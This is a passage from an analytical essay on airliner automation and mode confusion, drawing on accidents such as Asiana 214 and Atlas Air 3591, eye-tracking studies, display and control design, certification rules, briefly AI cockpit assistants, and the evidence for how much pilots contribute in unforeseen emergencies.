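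The stick shaker started at about 460 feet. The co-pilot began pushing the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over before he had finished. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. The captain then disconnected the autothrottle without adding thrust. By the time the crew pushed the levers fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet left. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

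Sarter and Woods had found a similar gap in their aborted takeoff scenario, on an earlier version of the same aircraft. In both situations, a pilot who moves the thrust levers by hand has to know that the autothrottle will move them back.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The runway's glide slope was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, selected the flight level change mode to descend faster. But the crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, which they would need if they broke off the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation started to climb.

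The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This caused an indirect mode change, putting the autothrottle in a mode displayed as HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them, so that he can adjust thrust by hand without switching the autothrottle off, but it also stops controlling speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow.

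He had some reason to believe this. In several other situations, the 777's autothrottle turns on by itself when the speed gets too low, but it does not do so in HOLD. An FAA test pilot had encountered the same exception in 2010 while testing the Boeing 787. On Asiana 214, the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. The pilots noticed that they were low and slow at about 200 feet but did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

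In its 2014 report, the NTSB listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent and inadequate monitoring of the speed first among the causes. It also cited the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained adequately. It estimated that the automatic low-speed function, if available, would have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

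In both accidents, the mode and airspeed displays were correct. The strongest reason to blame the crews' monitoring is that a pilot can see that the speed is 30 knots too low without knowing anything about modes. But a crew that relies on the autothrottle to hold speed will check the speed less often. The words RETARD and HOLD could have prompted the pilots to check it only if they had understood that no automation was maintaining the speed any longer.

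### A law or poor design?

Better design can't remove part of the trade-off. A new mode that does something no other mode does gives pilots more to learn and adds another state the automation could be in. Attention and training time don't grow to match. Woods and Sarter paraphrase a common complaint from airline training departments: "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." One response is to teach a basic set of modes and let pilots learn the rest on regular flights. Woods and Sarter point out that instructors may then cover the easiest parts and leave pilots to learn the hardest on their own.

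How hard the automation is to follow at any one moment depends much more on design. Only a few modes are active at a time, and a pilot who can see what those modes are doing and what will happen next doesn't have to keep the others in mind. Woods and Sarter therefore argue that better feedback can offset increasing complexity. They point to the moving map, which shows pilots at a glance where a programmed route will take them. The aircraft they studied had no equally good display for altitude.

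The incident reports seem to support them, since altitude and speed caused far more trouble than navigation. But the modes for altitude and speed also multiplied faster. By Vakil and Hansman's lists, they increased from 4 on the 727 to 16 on the 757, while the modes for steering left and right increased from 6 to 10. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the greater trouble with altitude comes from weaker feedback, more modes, or the way altitude and speed affect each other.

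Some of what makes automation hard to follow gives pilots no extra flexibility. The three software versions in one airline's fleet offered no useful extra choice. Vakil and Hansman found that when a pilot descending in flight level change turns the altitude knob to a target above the aircraft, the 737 starts to climb while the knob is still moving, whereas the 757 keeps descending until the knob stops. This difference doesn't help pilots either. They looked for a single consistent model behind the automation of nine airliner types and could not find one, and the avionics manufacturers they asked could not supply one. Vakil and Hansman attribute this to designers adding functions one at a time for decades.

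Poor design therefore accounts for a good deal of the problem, but probably not all of it. A well-designed aircraft can offer more modes than a badly designed one before its crews lose track of them. But each added mode still takes some training time and attention, and pilots will still understand the modes they rarely use least well. Vakil and Hansman also note that each generation of airliners has had fewer accidents per flight than the one before, despite having more modes. Other improvements contributed to that, but this record makes it hard to argue that the extra modes have made flying more dangerous overall.

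### Taking modes away

Removing modes is the obvious remedy, and manufacturers have sometimes done it. Boeing left the 747's turbulence mode out of the 757, perhaps because a better altitude hold could do the same job. It also substituted flight level change for a mode that controlled speed through pitch. Pilots lost little because more capable functions replaced both modes.

Other modes would be harder to remove. If a controller asked for a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot without vertical speed mode would have to fly it by hand or keep adjusting another mode. Without programmed descents, crews would have to work out when to start down and how to meet each altitude restriction, and would probably burn more fuel. Woods and Sarter report that airlines also disagree about which modes are basic, so a mode that one airline never teaches may be routine at another.

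The simulator experiment suggests that pilots use the different options. For a climb to 5,000 feet soon after takeoff, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a mode on the dial panel, which let them keep their heads up. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when they had more time, 11 of the 14 programmed the descent. Removing either method would have made one of these tasks slower or more awkward.

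Simplifying the transitions between modes may be better than removing modes, and Woods and Sarter give it very high priority. On the 777, the autothrottle could restore speed in HOLD as it does in other modes. On the 737, it could compare both radio altimeters before reducing thrust for landing. Neither change would take an option away from the pilot. With the first, the automation would take one more action without a command, but the pilot of Asiana 214 already expected it to do so.

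## How cockpits show pilots what the automation is doing

The mode and speed displays on Asiana 214 were correct, but the pilots did not act on them in time. To benefit from a mode display, a pilot has to look at it, notice that the mode has changed, and understand what the new mode will do. Pilots often fail at each of these steps, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

### Looking without noticing

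Around 2000, Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois studied where pilots look when the automation is flying. Mumaw described the set-up in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk he gave while at Boeing. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Three times, the researchers made the display show a mode that would not normally appear at that point, while the aircraft kept flying as before.

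Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the mode display | 2.5% |
| Average glance at the mode display | 0.40 seconds |
| Average glance at other parts of the main flight display | 0.60 seconds |
| Pilots who looked at each false mode | 10 to 12 of 20 |
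| Pilots who noticed that a mode was wrong | 1, for one of the three false modes |

The pilots had 60 chances in total to notice a false mode, and they did so once. The test was hard because the aircraft's behaviour gave no sign of a problem.

Later on the same flight, after a change of cruise altitude, the automation entered a mode in which the aircraft would not start its programmed descent unless the pilot took an extra step. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the display while it showed the wrong mode and done nothing about it. A more conspicuous display might have helped the seven who apparently never looked, but the nine who did look needed to recognise what the mode meant for the descent.

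Pilots have a good reason to spend little time looking at the mode display. Speed, altitude and attitude show what the aircraft is doing in any mode, and Sarter finds that pilots remember these values quite accurately. In another study she reviews, pilots never looked at the display after 40 percent of mode changes. Some of those changes were probably expected. But a pilot who relies on speed and altitude will discover a wrong mode only when the aircraft does something wrong or fails to do something it should.

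The display is also easy to miss. Sharp vision covers only about 2 degrees, or roughly an inch at the distance of the instrument panel, so a pilot looking at the speed scale can't read a mode label at the top of the screen. Many airliners draw a box around a new mode label for about ten seconds, after which it looks the same as an older one. Pilots usually check a mode change within ten seconds, according to Sarter, and tend to miss it altogether if they have not looked within 20.

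### Two pilots looking at the same thing

A second pilot should catch some of what the first one misses. If each pilot misses 40 percent of mode changes and their lapses are independent, only 16 percent will go unnoticed by both. That rises to 40 percent if they always look at the same things at the same time.

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display, and the pilot monitoring shifted attention in a similar way. Jarvis suggests that some of the inadequate monitoring described in accident reports may come from both pilots watching in parallel.

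Cross-checking can help pilots notice when their displays differ. In a simulator experiment with six Airbus A320 crews, researchers made the captain's and co-pilot's airspeed readings slowly diverge. Pilots who spent more time checking each other's display noticed the difference sooner.

Some airlines try to make monitoring more reliable by having pilots call out every mode change. This needs no new equipment, but the results are mixed. According to the FAA's *ACT ARC Rec 16-3* (2016), airlines reported that crews found the callouts a burden and missed them when workload was high. Crews also thought it counterproductive to announce changes they considered normal and expected.

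### Showing what the automation is trying to do

A Boeing 777 pilot needs several steps to work out whether the automation is controlling the speed. The pilot reads the autothrottle mode and has to remember that some modes, such as HOLD, do not control speed. The autopilot may still be controlling speed with the elevator, so the pilot also reads the pitch mode and checks whether the autopilot is on.

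One proposed display draws a green border around each value that the automation is controlling. If nothing is controlling the speed, the speed scale has no border. Researchers tested the borders on a simulated 777 display with 12 pilots and eight aerospace engineers. With the borders, the participants needed shorter glances and reported lower workload. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) also reports better awareness, based on how often participants looked at parts of the display.

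This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A glance is poor evidence of awareness, since the nine 747 pilots looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. In the test with the engineers, participants had to announce changes in the mode text but not explain what the modes would do. The borders also have a weakness in a case like Asiana 214, because the pilot has to notice that a border has disappeared.

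Another approach replaces mode names with descriptions of what the aircraft will do. Feary and colleagues tested one such display for NASA in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), using airline pilots on a complete simulated flight. Pilots with extra training in how the automation manages climbs and descents performed better than those without it, and pilots with both the training and the new display did better still. No group used the display without the training, so the experiment can't show how well the display works alone.

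Plain descriptions would probably have helped most with the missed descent on the 747. "Holding altitude, will not descend" is much harder to misunderstand than an abbreviation that differs by a few letters from the one the pilot expects. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) argues that automation should show its present state, any transition about to happen, and any condition preventing one. Designers can easily overlook the last of these, because a mode that fails to engage produces no change for the pilot to see. Barshi, a NASA researcher, gives the example of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. He thinks the pilots probably did not recognise that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode and never started following the programmed route.

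### Drawing the path ahead

On some airliners, a vertical situation display adds to the moving map by showing the terrain and the aircraft's path from the side. This can make some mode errors obvious, such as confusing a descent angle of 2.5 degrees with a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute. At 150 knots, that mistake produces a descent of more than 9 degrees. From 3,000 feet above flat ground, the path would reach the ground about 3 nautical miles ahead instead of the intended 11.

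However, a simple version of this display extends the aircraft's current path in a straight line. When the aircraft is flying level before its descent point, the line is level whether or not the aircraft will start its descent. To reveal a missed descent in advance, the display has to predict what the active and armed modes will do later. NASA has built such predictions and tried them in simulators.

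The evidence for these displays comes mainly from simulators. Their benefit would be hard to measure from accident records, because the aircraft that have them also differ from older ones in many other ways. Their predictions can also be wrong if the underlying assumptions are wrong. If a display relies on the same false sensor reading as the autopilot, it may show a reassuring path that the aircraft will not follow.

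### Cues that pilots can notice without looking

Pilots are good at detecting light and movement in the corner of the eye, even where they cannot read text. In 2001, Nikolic and Sarter compared ordinary mode indications with two kinds of peripheral cue in a simulator. With either kind, pilots noticed more of the uncommanded mode changes and reacted faster. The peripheral cues interfered with other visual tasks no more than the ordinary indications did.

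Vibrations can alert pilots to changes in the automation while leaving their eyes free. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested three groups of flight instructors. When the automation changed its status, one group received only visual cues, another only vibrations from a small device on the wrist, and the third both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that pilots with only visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. In one case, pilots with the device responded in about two seconds, compared with five for those relying on visual cues. For most other events, the difference was about one second.

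The pilots sometimes missed a vibration when the arm that felt it was busy, such as when moving the controls, so the cue is least dependable when a pilot is flying by hand. A single vibration also signals only that something has changed. It would have prompted some of the 747 pilots to look at the mode display, but would not have helped those who looked and saw nothing wrong.

Forces on the controls can give more specific information. On the 777, the trim stops relieving the force on the column if the pilot lets the speed fall too low, so the pilot has to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The growing force indicates that the aircraft is slow and that relaxing the pull will help. A stick shaker also warns the pilot through the hands, but the pilot has to know which way to move the column.

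Pilots can respond wrongly even to a strong cue. On Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the captain pulled back when the stick shaker activated. He kept pulling against the stick pusher, a device that moves the column forward to prevent or end a stall. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried using forces and vibrations on a sidestick to indicate the limits of an Airbus. Their simulator trials help in designing the cues but can't show whether the cues would prevent stalls in airline service.

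### Levers that move and sticks that do not

Boeing and Airbus made different choices about how much pilots should be able to tell from the controls. The autothrottle on a Boeing moves the thrust levers, while Airbus pilots normally leave the levers in one position as the autothrust changes the engines' power. The columns on a Boeing are linked, so moving one moves the other, but the sidesticks on today's Airbus airliners are not.

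| Control | What the other pilot can perceive through it |
|---|---|
| Moving thrust levers | Changes in commanded thrust, by sight or touch |
| Fixed Airbus thrust levers | The most thrust the autothrust may use; actual thrust appears on the engine display |
| Linked columns | The direction and size of the pilot's or autopilot's inputs |
| Uncoupled sidesticks | Nothing through the other stick; lights and a voice warn if both pilots make inputs |
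| Active sidesticks | The other pilot's inputs, which motors reproduce |

Moving thrust levers can help a pilot notice a thrust change while looking elsewhere. But a pilot who expects the change has no reason to question it. On Turkish Airlines 1951's approach to Amsterdam, the levers moved to idle when the crew needed to slow down, as they expected. The levers also provide no cue when the autothrottle should add power and does not, as on Asiana 214, because they stay still.

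Fixed thrust levers need no mechanism to move them, which removes faults like the one on Sriwijaya Air 182. Pilots must instead follow thrust on the engine display and speed on a scale with a trend arrow. These displays show the necessary information, but the eye-tracking results give reason to doubt that pilots will always look in time.

The case for linking the two pilots' controls is stronger. Airbus computers add the two pilots' sidestick inputs, up to the limit of one stick. If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel, and each pilot may think the aircraft is not responding. Either pilot can hold down a button to take priority and cancel the other stick's inputs, but must first realise that this is necessary. With linked columns, each pilot would feel the other's force. The pilot monitoring can also see how much control the pilot flying is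 using, which is especially useful during a landing, when there is little time to wait for the aircraft to respond.

Yet linked columns do not guarantee that pilots will notice a conflict. In April 2022, the pilots of an Air France 777 broke off an approach to Paris and both made control inputs for almost a minute, partly in opposite directions. The aircraft climbed away safely, but BEA found that the pilots had not noticed the conflict.

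Evidence beyond individual accidents is limited. In a 1998 survey by Field and Harris, airline pilots reported using the movement of linked controls for information. That shows pilots value the cue, but a survey can't measure how many errors it helps them catch. A few small simulator studies have compared linked and unlinked sticks. The accident record is poorly suited to comparing them, as it is to comparing hard and soft limits.

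Active sidesticks, which Gulfstream already uses on the G500 business jet, weaken the argument for leaving the two pilots' sticks uncoupled. Motors link the sticks electronically, so pilots can feel each other's inputs in a fly-by-wire aircraft with sidesticks. The motors can also add force near a limit. They and their software add cost and new ways to fail, but existing designs show that manufacturers can get them certified.

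### What rule 25.1302 requires

Section 25.1302 of the US certification rules covers all equipment the crew uses from their normal seats, not only the autopilot. It took effect in 2013, after EASA adopted a very similar rule.

The rule requires controls and information to be clear, accessible, and usable in a way that fits the urgency of the task. Where safety depends on it, the crew must be able to tell the effects of their actions. Paragraph (c) requires the equipment behaviour that matters to the crew to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let them intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as is practical, the equipment must also help them manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect.

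The FAA's guidance separates the behaviour that matters to pilots from the logic inside the computer. Pilots need to understand the system well enough to plan their actions and operate it, but they don't need to know every calculation. A display can therefore leave out most of the computer's workings and still comply, though it may fail to comply if a simple label hides a difference that affects the flight path.

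To show compliance, the manufacturer identifies the crew's tasks and the features that might cause trouble. New, complex or highly integrated systems need closer examination. The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on suitable evidence. A comparison with an approved design may be enough for a familiar feature, but pilots may have to try a new one in a mock-up, a simulator or the aircraft itself, including in cases where something fails or the crew makes a likely mistake.

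The rule sets no minimum detection rate. If only four of 20 pilots correct a mode before a descent, someone still has to judge whether the design, the training or the scenario is responsible. This flexibility is useful because missing the loss of speed control is much more serious than missing a harmless change. But without a minimum, the result depends heavily on the scenarios. A test in which pilots know a mode change is coming is weak evidence of whether they will notice one during a busy approach.

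The rule is written for qualified pilots trained on the equipment, so a manufacturer can make awkward behaviour more predictable by teaching pilots about it. This is reasonable up to a point, but the 747 pilots were trained and still did not notice that they were in the wrong descent mode. That is a reason to test whether pilots can apply what they learned, especially about modes they rarely see. Aircraft that the FAA approved before 2013 did not have to meet the rule, and newer versions of those aircraft can keep older requirements for some unchanged parts.

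### When more information does not help

Every new cue competes with the others for the pilot's attention. A voice announcement may help a pilot who is looking out of the window, but it can drown out a radio call or another warning. If every mode had its own vibration, pilots would have another code to learn. It seems better to reserve the strongest cues for changes that are unexpected and can quickly become dangerous, such as the automation no longer controlling speed during an approach.

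Another way to reduce unnecessary alerts is to track the pilot's gaze and avoid drawing attention again to values the pilot has already looked at. *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting* describes a simulator experiment in which ten pilots flew with and without alerts based on their gaze. However, a pilot may look at a value without noticing it, so a system that treats a glance as awareness could withhold an alert when the pilot most needs it. Sarter adds that such a system would need information about which scanning pattern suits the situation, and researchers have not yet settled that for crews.

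Explanations also take time to read. At a typical reading speed of about four words per second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds. The crew of Turkish Airlines 1951 took nine seconds from the start of the stall warning to apply full thrust, which was too long. An average glance lasts 0.40 seconds, enough to read one or two words. In an emergency, the display should show the immediate action or the state that matters most, and show the reasons later.

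A clear display is of limited use if the crew can't correct the problem it shows. The Lufthansa commander over Spain saw the protection band rising but did not know which switch would stop the false protection. If the computers could identify the suspect sensors, a better display would have named them and indicated which switch to use.

### AI assistants

The same problems arise with AI assistants that would diagnose faults or suggest actions. For the 2021 paper *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot. The pilots wanted to keep the final say and to have an assistant explain its advice, especially when they disagreed with it. But they worried more that it would fail in complex situations and give them extra work, such as dismissing unsuitable suggestions. An explanation does not remove these problems if the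 advice is wrong or the pilot has no time to check it.

Saunders and colleagues tested a design for an assistant with four professional pilots, in scenarios where an engine failed or a pilot was incapacitated. The design combined visual, spoken and physical cues in different ways. The pilots disliked the spoken narration, mainly because it could mask important sounds and delay urgent tasks. The study also found that existing procedures fit poorly with how the design divided authority between the assistant and the pilots. A test with four pilots can expose a problem like this, but it is far too small to measure how often an assistant would help or mislead a crew.

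In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks designers to match an explanation's detail to the user's task and its timing to the urgency of the situation, and to let users ask for more detail. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The two small studies support EASA's concern with timing, but neither tested whether explanations that follow its guidance help crews reject bad advice.

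## How much pilots add when something unforeseen happens

A cockpit display can show only the states and faults that its designers thought of, and nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong with an aircraft. The main argument for keeping pilots in charge is that someone on board should be able to work out what to do when an unforeseen problem occurs.

This argument holds only if designers sometimes miss a situation that matters and pilots can then do something useful that the computers can't, such as changing the goal of the flight, using evidence that no sensor supplies, or using a control for a purpose nobody intended. Pilots must also do more good this way than they do harm by overriding automation that is working properly. Famous rescues are good evidence that designers miss things and that pilots can improvise, but much weaker evidence that the good outweighs the harm.

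An autopilot that is holding altitude can raise the nose after it drops, whatever made it drop. It can therefore correct for causes that nobody foresaw, as the autopilot on the JetBlue A320 did, provided that its sensors are right, its controls still work and its target still makes sense. On Qantas 72 the sensor data was wrong, and on United Airlines Flight 232 the controls stopped working. On US Airways 1549 the target no longer made sense, because the aircraft could not reach a runway and the captain had to choose a river.

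### Steering a DC-10 with its engines

On 19 July 1989, a United DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet over Iowa when the fan disc of its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. These systems move all the main control surfaces, so the control columns and the autopilot both became useless. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this failure so unlikely that no procedure existed for it.

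When the aircraft began rolling to the right, the captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings started to come level. With more thrust on the right, the nose swings left, so the right wing moves faster through the air and makes more lift, and the aircraft banks left. Changing the thrust on both engines together mainly changes the climb or descent, because an aircraft left to itself tends to return to its trimmed speed.

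It does not settle at that speed smoothly. It swings up and down in a phugoid, and a standard approximation gives the time for one complete swing:

T ≈ π√2 × V / g

At 215 knots, each swing of the nose down and back up takes about 50 seconds. To damp the swing, the pilots had to add thrust while the nose was falling and the speed was increasing, and reduce it while the nose was rising. This is the opposite of what pilots normally do, and the engines took several seconds to respond. A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger worked the throttles for much of the flight.

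They reached the airport at Sioux City after about 44 minutes. The aircraft hit the ground at about 215 knots, descending at more than 1,600 feet per minute, and broke up, but 184 people survived. The NTSB concluded from simulator trials that an aircraft in this condition could be flown but not landed successfully on a runway, and that pilots could not usefully train for it.

The pilots' contribution is clearer in this rescue than in the others discussed here. The aircraft was already rolling over when the captain moved the throttle, and nothing else on board could have stopped the roll.

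But a computer could have done the same if someone had programmed it to. After the accident, NASA engineers developed software that steers an aircraft by thrust alone. In August 1995, a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, by selecting a direction and a descent angle while the computer adjusted the engines. The pilots' advantage in 1989 was that they could find the method on the spot, and engineers could program it once the crew had shown it was possible. The software never became standard on airliners, so a crew with the same failure today would probably still have to improvise.

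### Asking what still works

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris tore through the wing, cutting wiring and damaging the fuel and hydraulic systems. The captain set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading, which levelled the aircraft. The autothrust had stopped working, so he reduced thrust by hand.

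The warning screen filled with dozens of messages, many with their own procedure. The software could rank the faults, but it could not assess whether each procedure still made sense with a wing full of holes. One procedure called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but the crew decided against it because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and asked what still worked, and whether that was enough to fly and land.

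The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures while the autopilot did most of the flying. They then used a computer program to calculate the landing distance. It returned no result until they corrected an entry that assumed a wet runway, and then it predicted that the aircraft would stop with about 100 metres to spare. They also checked how the aircraft handled before committing to land. The autopilot disconnected more than once during the approach. The captain flew the last 1,000 feet or so by hand, and nobody was hurt.

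This is good evidence that pilots can combine information in ways the designers had not provided for. It is harder to tell how much difference this made, because the flight control computers had kept the damaged aircraft controllable, and the decision about the fuel may have prevented a disaster or changed nothing. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, including two check captains and a relief pilot. An ordinary crew of two would have had less time to question each message.

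### Banking to stop the nose rising

On 24 May 2011, a Dassault Falcon 7X, a fly-by-wire business jet, was descending towards Kuala Lumpur with three people on board when its horizontal tail moved to the full nose-up position in 15 seconds. BEA's *Serious incident on 24 May 2011 during descent to Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2016) attributes this to a badly soldered joint in the unit that controls the trim motor.

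The faulty joint disrupted the unit's internal power supply. The unit then drove the motor in the nose-up direction while signaling that the motor was turning nose-down. As the nose rose, the flight control computers commanded nose-down trim. This command matched the false signal, so the monitor comparing the two did not detect the fault. A check on the motor's electric current also missed it, because the check's designers had not considered that the power supply could produce such a voltage.

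In its safety analysis, Dassault had estimated the chance of an unstoppable control-surface runaway at 2.2 in ten billion per flight hour. If that had been right, the chance of even one such runaway in the roughly 75,000 hours the fleet had flown would have been about 1 in 60,000. But Dassault had left failures of this control unit out of the analysis because it expected the monitors to catch a trim runaway early. According to an industry standard quoted by BEA, finding every failure mode of anything but the simplest components is "extremely difficult and sometimes impossible".

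For the first eight seconds, the computers held the nose down with the elevators, using about two-thirds of their travel. The co-pilot, who was flying, then pushed his sidestick forward, which disconnected the autopilot. Even a full push could not overcome the nose-up force from the tail. The pilots could not trim by hand either, because manual trim was available only after the automatic trim had failed, and the computers had not detected a failure. The pilots had no procedure for this kind of runaway.

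With the nose 25 degrees up, the co-pilot rolled the aircraft hard to the right, at one point to 98 degrees of bank. Lift acts at right angles to the wings, so banking tilts it sideways. At 50 degrees of bank, only 64 percent of the lift points upwards. Lift of about 1.6 g is then just enough to support the aircraft, and the sideways part turns it instead of making it climb.

The captain did not know what the co-pilot was trying to do, and moved his own stick the other way. The computers added the two inputs together, which reduced the bank and raised the nose further, to more than 40 degrees. The co-pilot shouted at him to stop and held down his priority button. He later steadied the aircraft at about 50 degrees of bank. When that brought no lasting improvement, the captain intervened again. The flight therefore gives an unusually direct comparison of what happened with and without the bank,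 while the tail stayed fully nose-up:

| | Pitch | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Held at about 50° of bank for some 40 seconds | Steady at 10° nose-up | Steady at 200 knots |
| Wings brought level over about 12 seconds | Rises to about 30° nose-up | Falls to 125 knots |

Banking helped, but it did not fix the fault. The motor kept pushing against its stop until it overheated, and a temperature monitor switched control to a second channel, which moved the tail back. The event lasted 2 minutes and 36 seconds. The co-pilot kept the aircraft flying long enough for this safeguard to work, although its designers had not meant it for this fault.

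He knew the manoeuvre from his time as a fighter pilot, when he had often practised a bombing technique in which the pilot pulls the nose up, releases the bomb, and then banks steeply to bring the nose down. Guidance for airline pilots had also recommended banking when the elevator could not lower the nose, but he said he had never been trained to recover from such situations in his airline career. The designers had missed the fault, but a remedy for it already existed.

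### Atlas Air 3591

On 23 February 2019, a Boeing 767 cargo plane was descending towards Houston with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. At about 6,300 feet, the go-around mode switched on. The co-pilot was flying and would normally have had his hand on the speed brake lever, close to one of the go-around switches. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* (2020) concludes that turbulence probably knocked his wrist or watch against the switch.

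The engines gained power and the nose began to rise. If the pilots had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have started to climb. That would have been inconvenient, especially because controllers wanted the flight to pass beneath departing traffic, but the crew could have dealt with it by selecting another mode.

Instead, the co-pilot pushed the nose down. The aircraft was probably in cloud, where he could not see the horizon, and the balance organs of the inner ear can't distinguish acceleration from tilt. A forward acceleration of a feels like a nose-up tilt with this angle:

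θ = arctan(a / g)

An acceleration of 0.2 g feels like an extra 11 degrees of pitch. The co-pilot exclaimed that they were stalling, but the aircraft was nowhere near a stall and no stall warning had sounded. His push on the controls overpowered the autopilot without disconnecting it. The captain had been setting up the approach and talking to controllers, and he did not take over decisively. About 25 seconds after the mode changed, he asked what was going on. Someone pulled the nose up for the last seven seconds, too late to prevent the crash. The aircraft hit a marsh 32 seconds after the mode change, killing all three people on board.

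Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The argument for human control is that a pilot can use evidence the automation does not have. The co-pilot did this, but his evidence was false. The displays in front of him showed the correct attitude and speed.

The NTSB put much weight on this pilot's history. He had struggled in training at several airlines, tended to act impulsively when surprised, and had hidden part of his record from Atlas. Better screening might well have prevented the accident, but an aircraft that gives its pilots authority gives it to every pilot an airline employs, even on their worst day. The captain, who had no such record of concealment, did not stop the dive either.

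The accident also exposes a gap in the argument that pilots should have the last word when something unforeseen happens, because someone must first decide whether it has happened. An accidental mode change can feel like an emergency to a pilot. The pilot of Air France 447 responded to a foreseen fault as if it were unforeseen, even though there was a written procedure for it.

### What the counts of malfunctions measure

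Single cases can't show how often pilots help. The best-known figures come from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which compared ordinary flights with incidents and accidents:

| Flights examined | Share with an aircraft malfunction as a threat or factor |
|---|---|
| Normal flights | 20% |
| Major incidents | Over 50% |
| Accidents | 15% |

The first figure comes from trained observers who sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record "threats", meaning anything that can complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margins. The other two come from the working group's coding of investigation reports. The observers also found bad weather on almost 60 percent of flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first planned it and entered it in the flight management system.

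These figures show that pilots routinely deal with problems, but they are weak evidence about unforeseen events, because most malfunctions have a checklist and a computer could carry out many of those checklists. The working group did find serious incidents in which no procedure existed and the crew had to rely on their own knowledge. Some of the people it interviewed feared that such failures were becoming more common as aircraft systems grew more interconnected, though this was their opinion rather than a measured trend.

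The working group describes its major incidents as cases in which pilots successfully dealt with the malfunction. These incidents are largely successes by definition, because a flight that ends badly enough counts as an accident. Comparing incidents with accidents therefore doesn't show how often pilots succeed. Calculating a success rate would require data on all the serious malfunctions in a given number of flights, including how each one ended.

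### Looking for accidents that did not happen

Aviation investigators study failed flights in great detail but know little about why millions of others succeed. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a paper by NASA researchers, tries to fill this gap. It compares aviation safety data with a problem from the Second World War, when military planners wanted to add armour to bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that they should protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation investigators have the reverse problem, because they learn mainly from the flights that failed.

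Holbrook and colleagues interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers about how they anticipate, notice and respond to disturbances, and then looked for the same habits in flight recordings. For example, one crew changed the selected speed early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet, and another slowed the descent for the same reason. Pilots rarely report such actions, because they see them as part of the job.

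The method can show that crews make adjustments before something goes wrong, but not how many accidents this prevents. Suppose 200 flights have a malfunction, the crew acts on every one, and all 200 land safely. If 199 would have landed safely anyway, the pilots saved one flight. If only 150 would have, they saved 50. The records look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to find out what would have happened if the crew hadn't acted, for example by using a simulation or a comparable flight on which nobody intervened.

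Holbrook and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they claim that pilots' everyday judgements are "often the difference between an accident and a non-event". They also describe the working group's 20 percent as flights with malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which is a stronger claim than calling a malfunction a threat. Their criticism of the usual data still holds, because counting only failures underestimates pilots, though nobody yet knows by how much.

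### Why "human error" percentages settle little

People who want to remove pilots from the cockpit often point out that most accidents involve human error. The figure depends on what is counted. Woods and Sarter say human performance played a part in 70 or 75 percent of mishaps, and Holbrook and colleagues cite "up to 80%". In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017) say flight crews were a causal factor in over 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft.

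These numbers don't measure the share of accidents that would disappear without pilots. Most accidents have several causes, and a crew error may follow from a fault or a confusing design, as on the 737 MAX. The percentages also leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. Suppose there are ten accidents a year, seven of them involving pilot error, and full automation at best removes those seven. If pilots had also been preventing three accidents a year that the automation could not, the total would fall from ten to six. It would rise to 23 if they had been preventing 20. In both cases, pilot error was involved in 70 percent of the original accidents.

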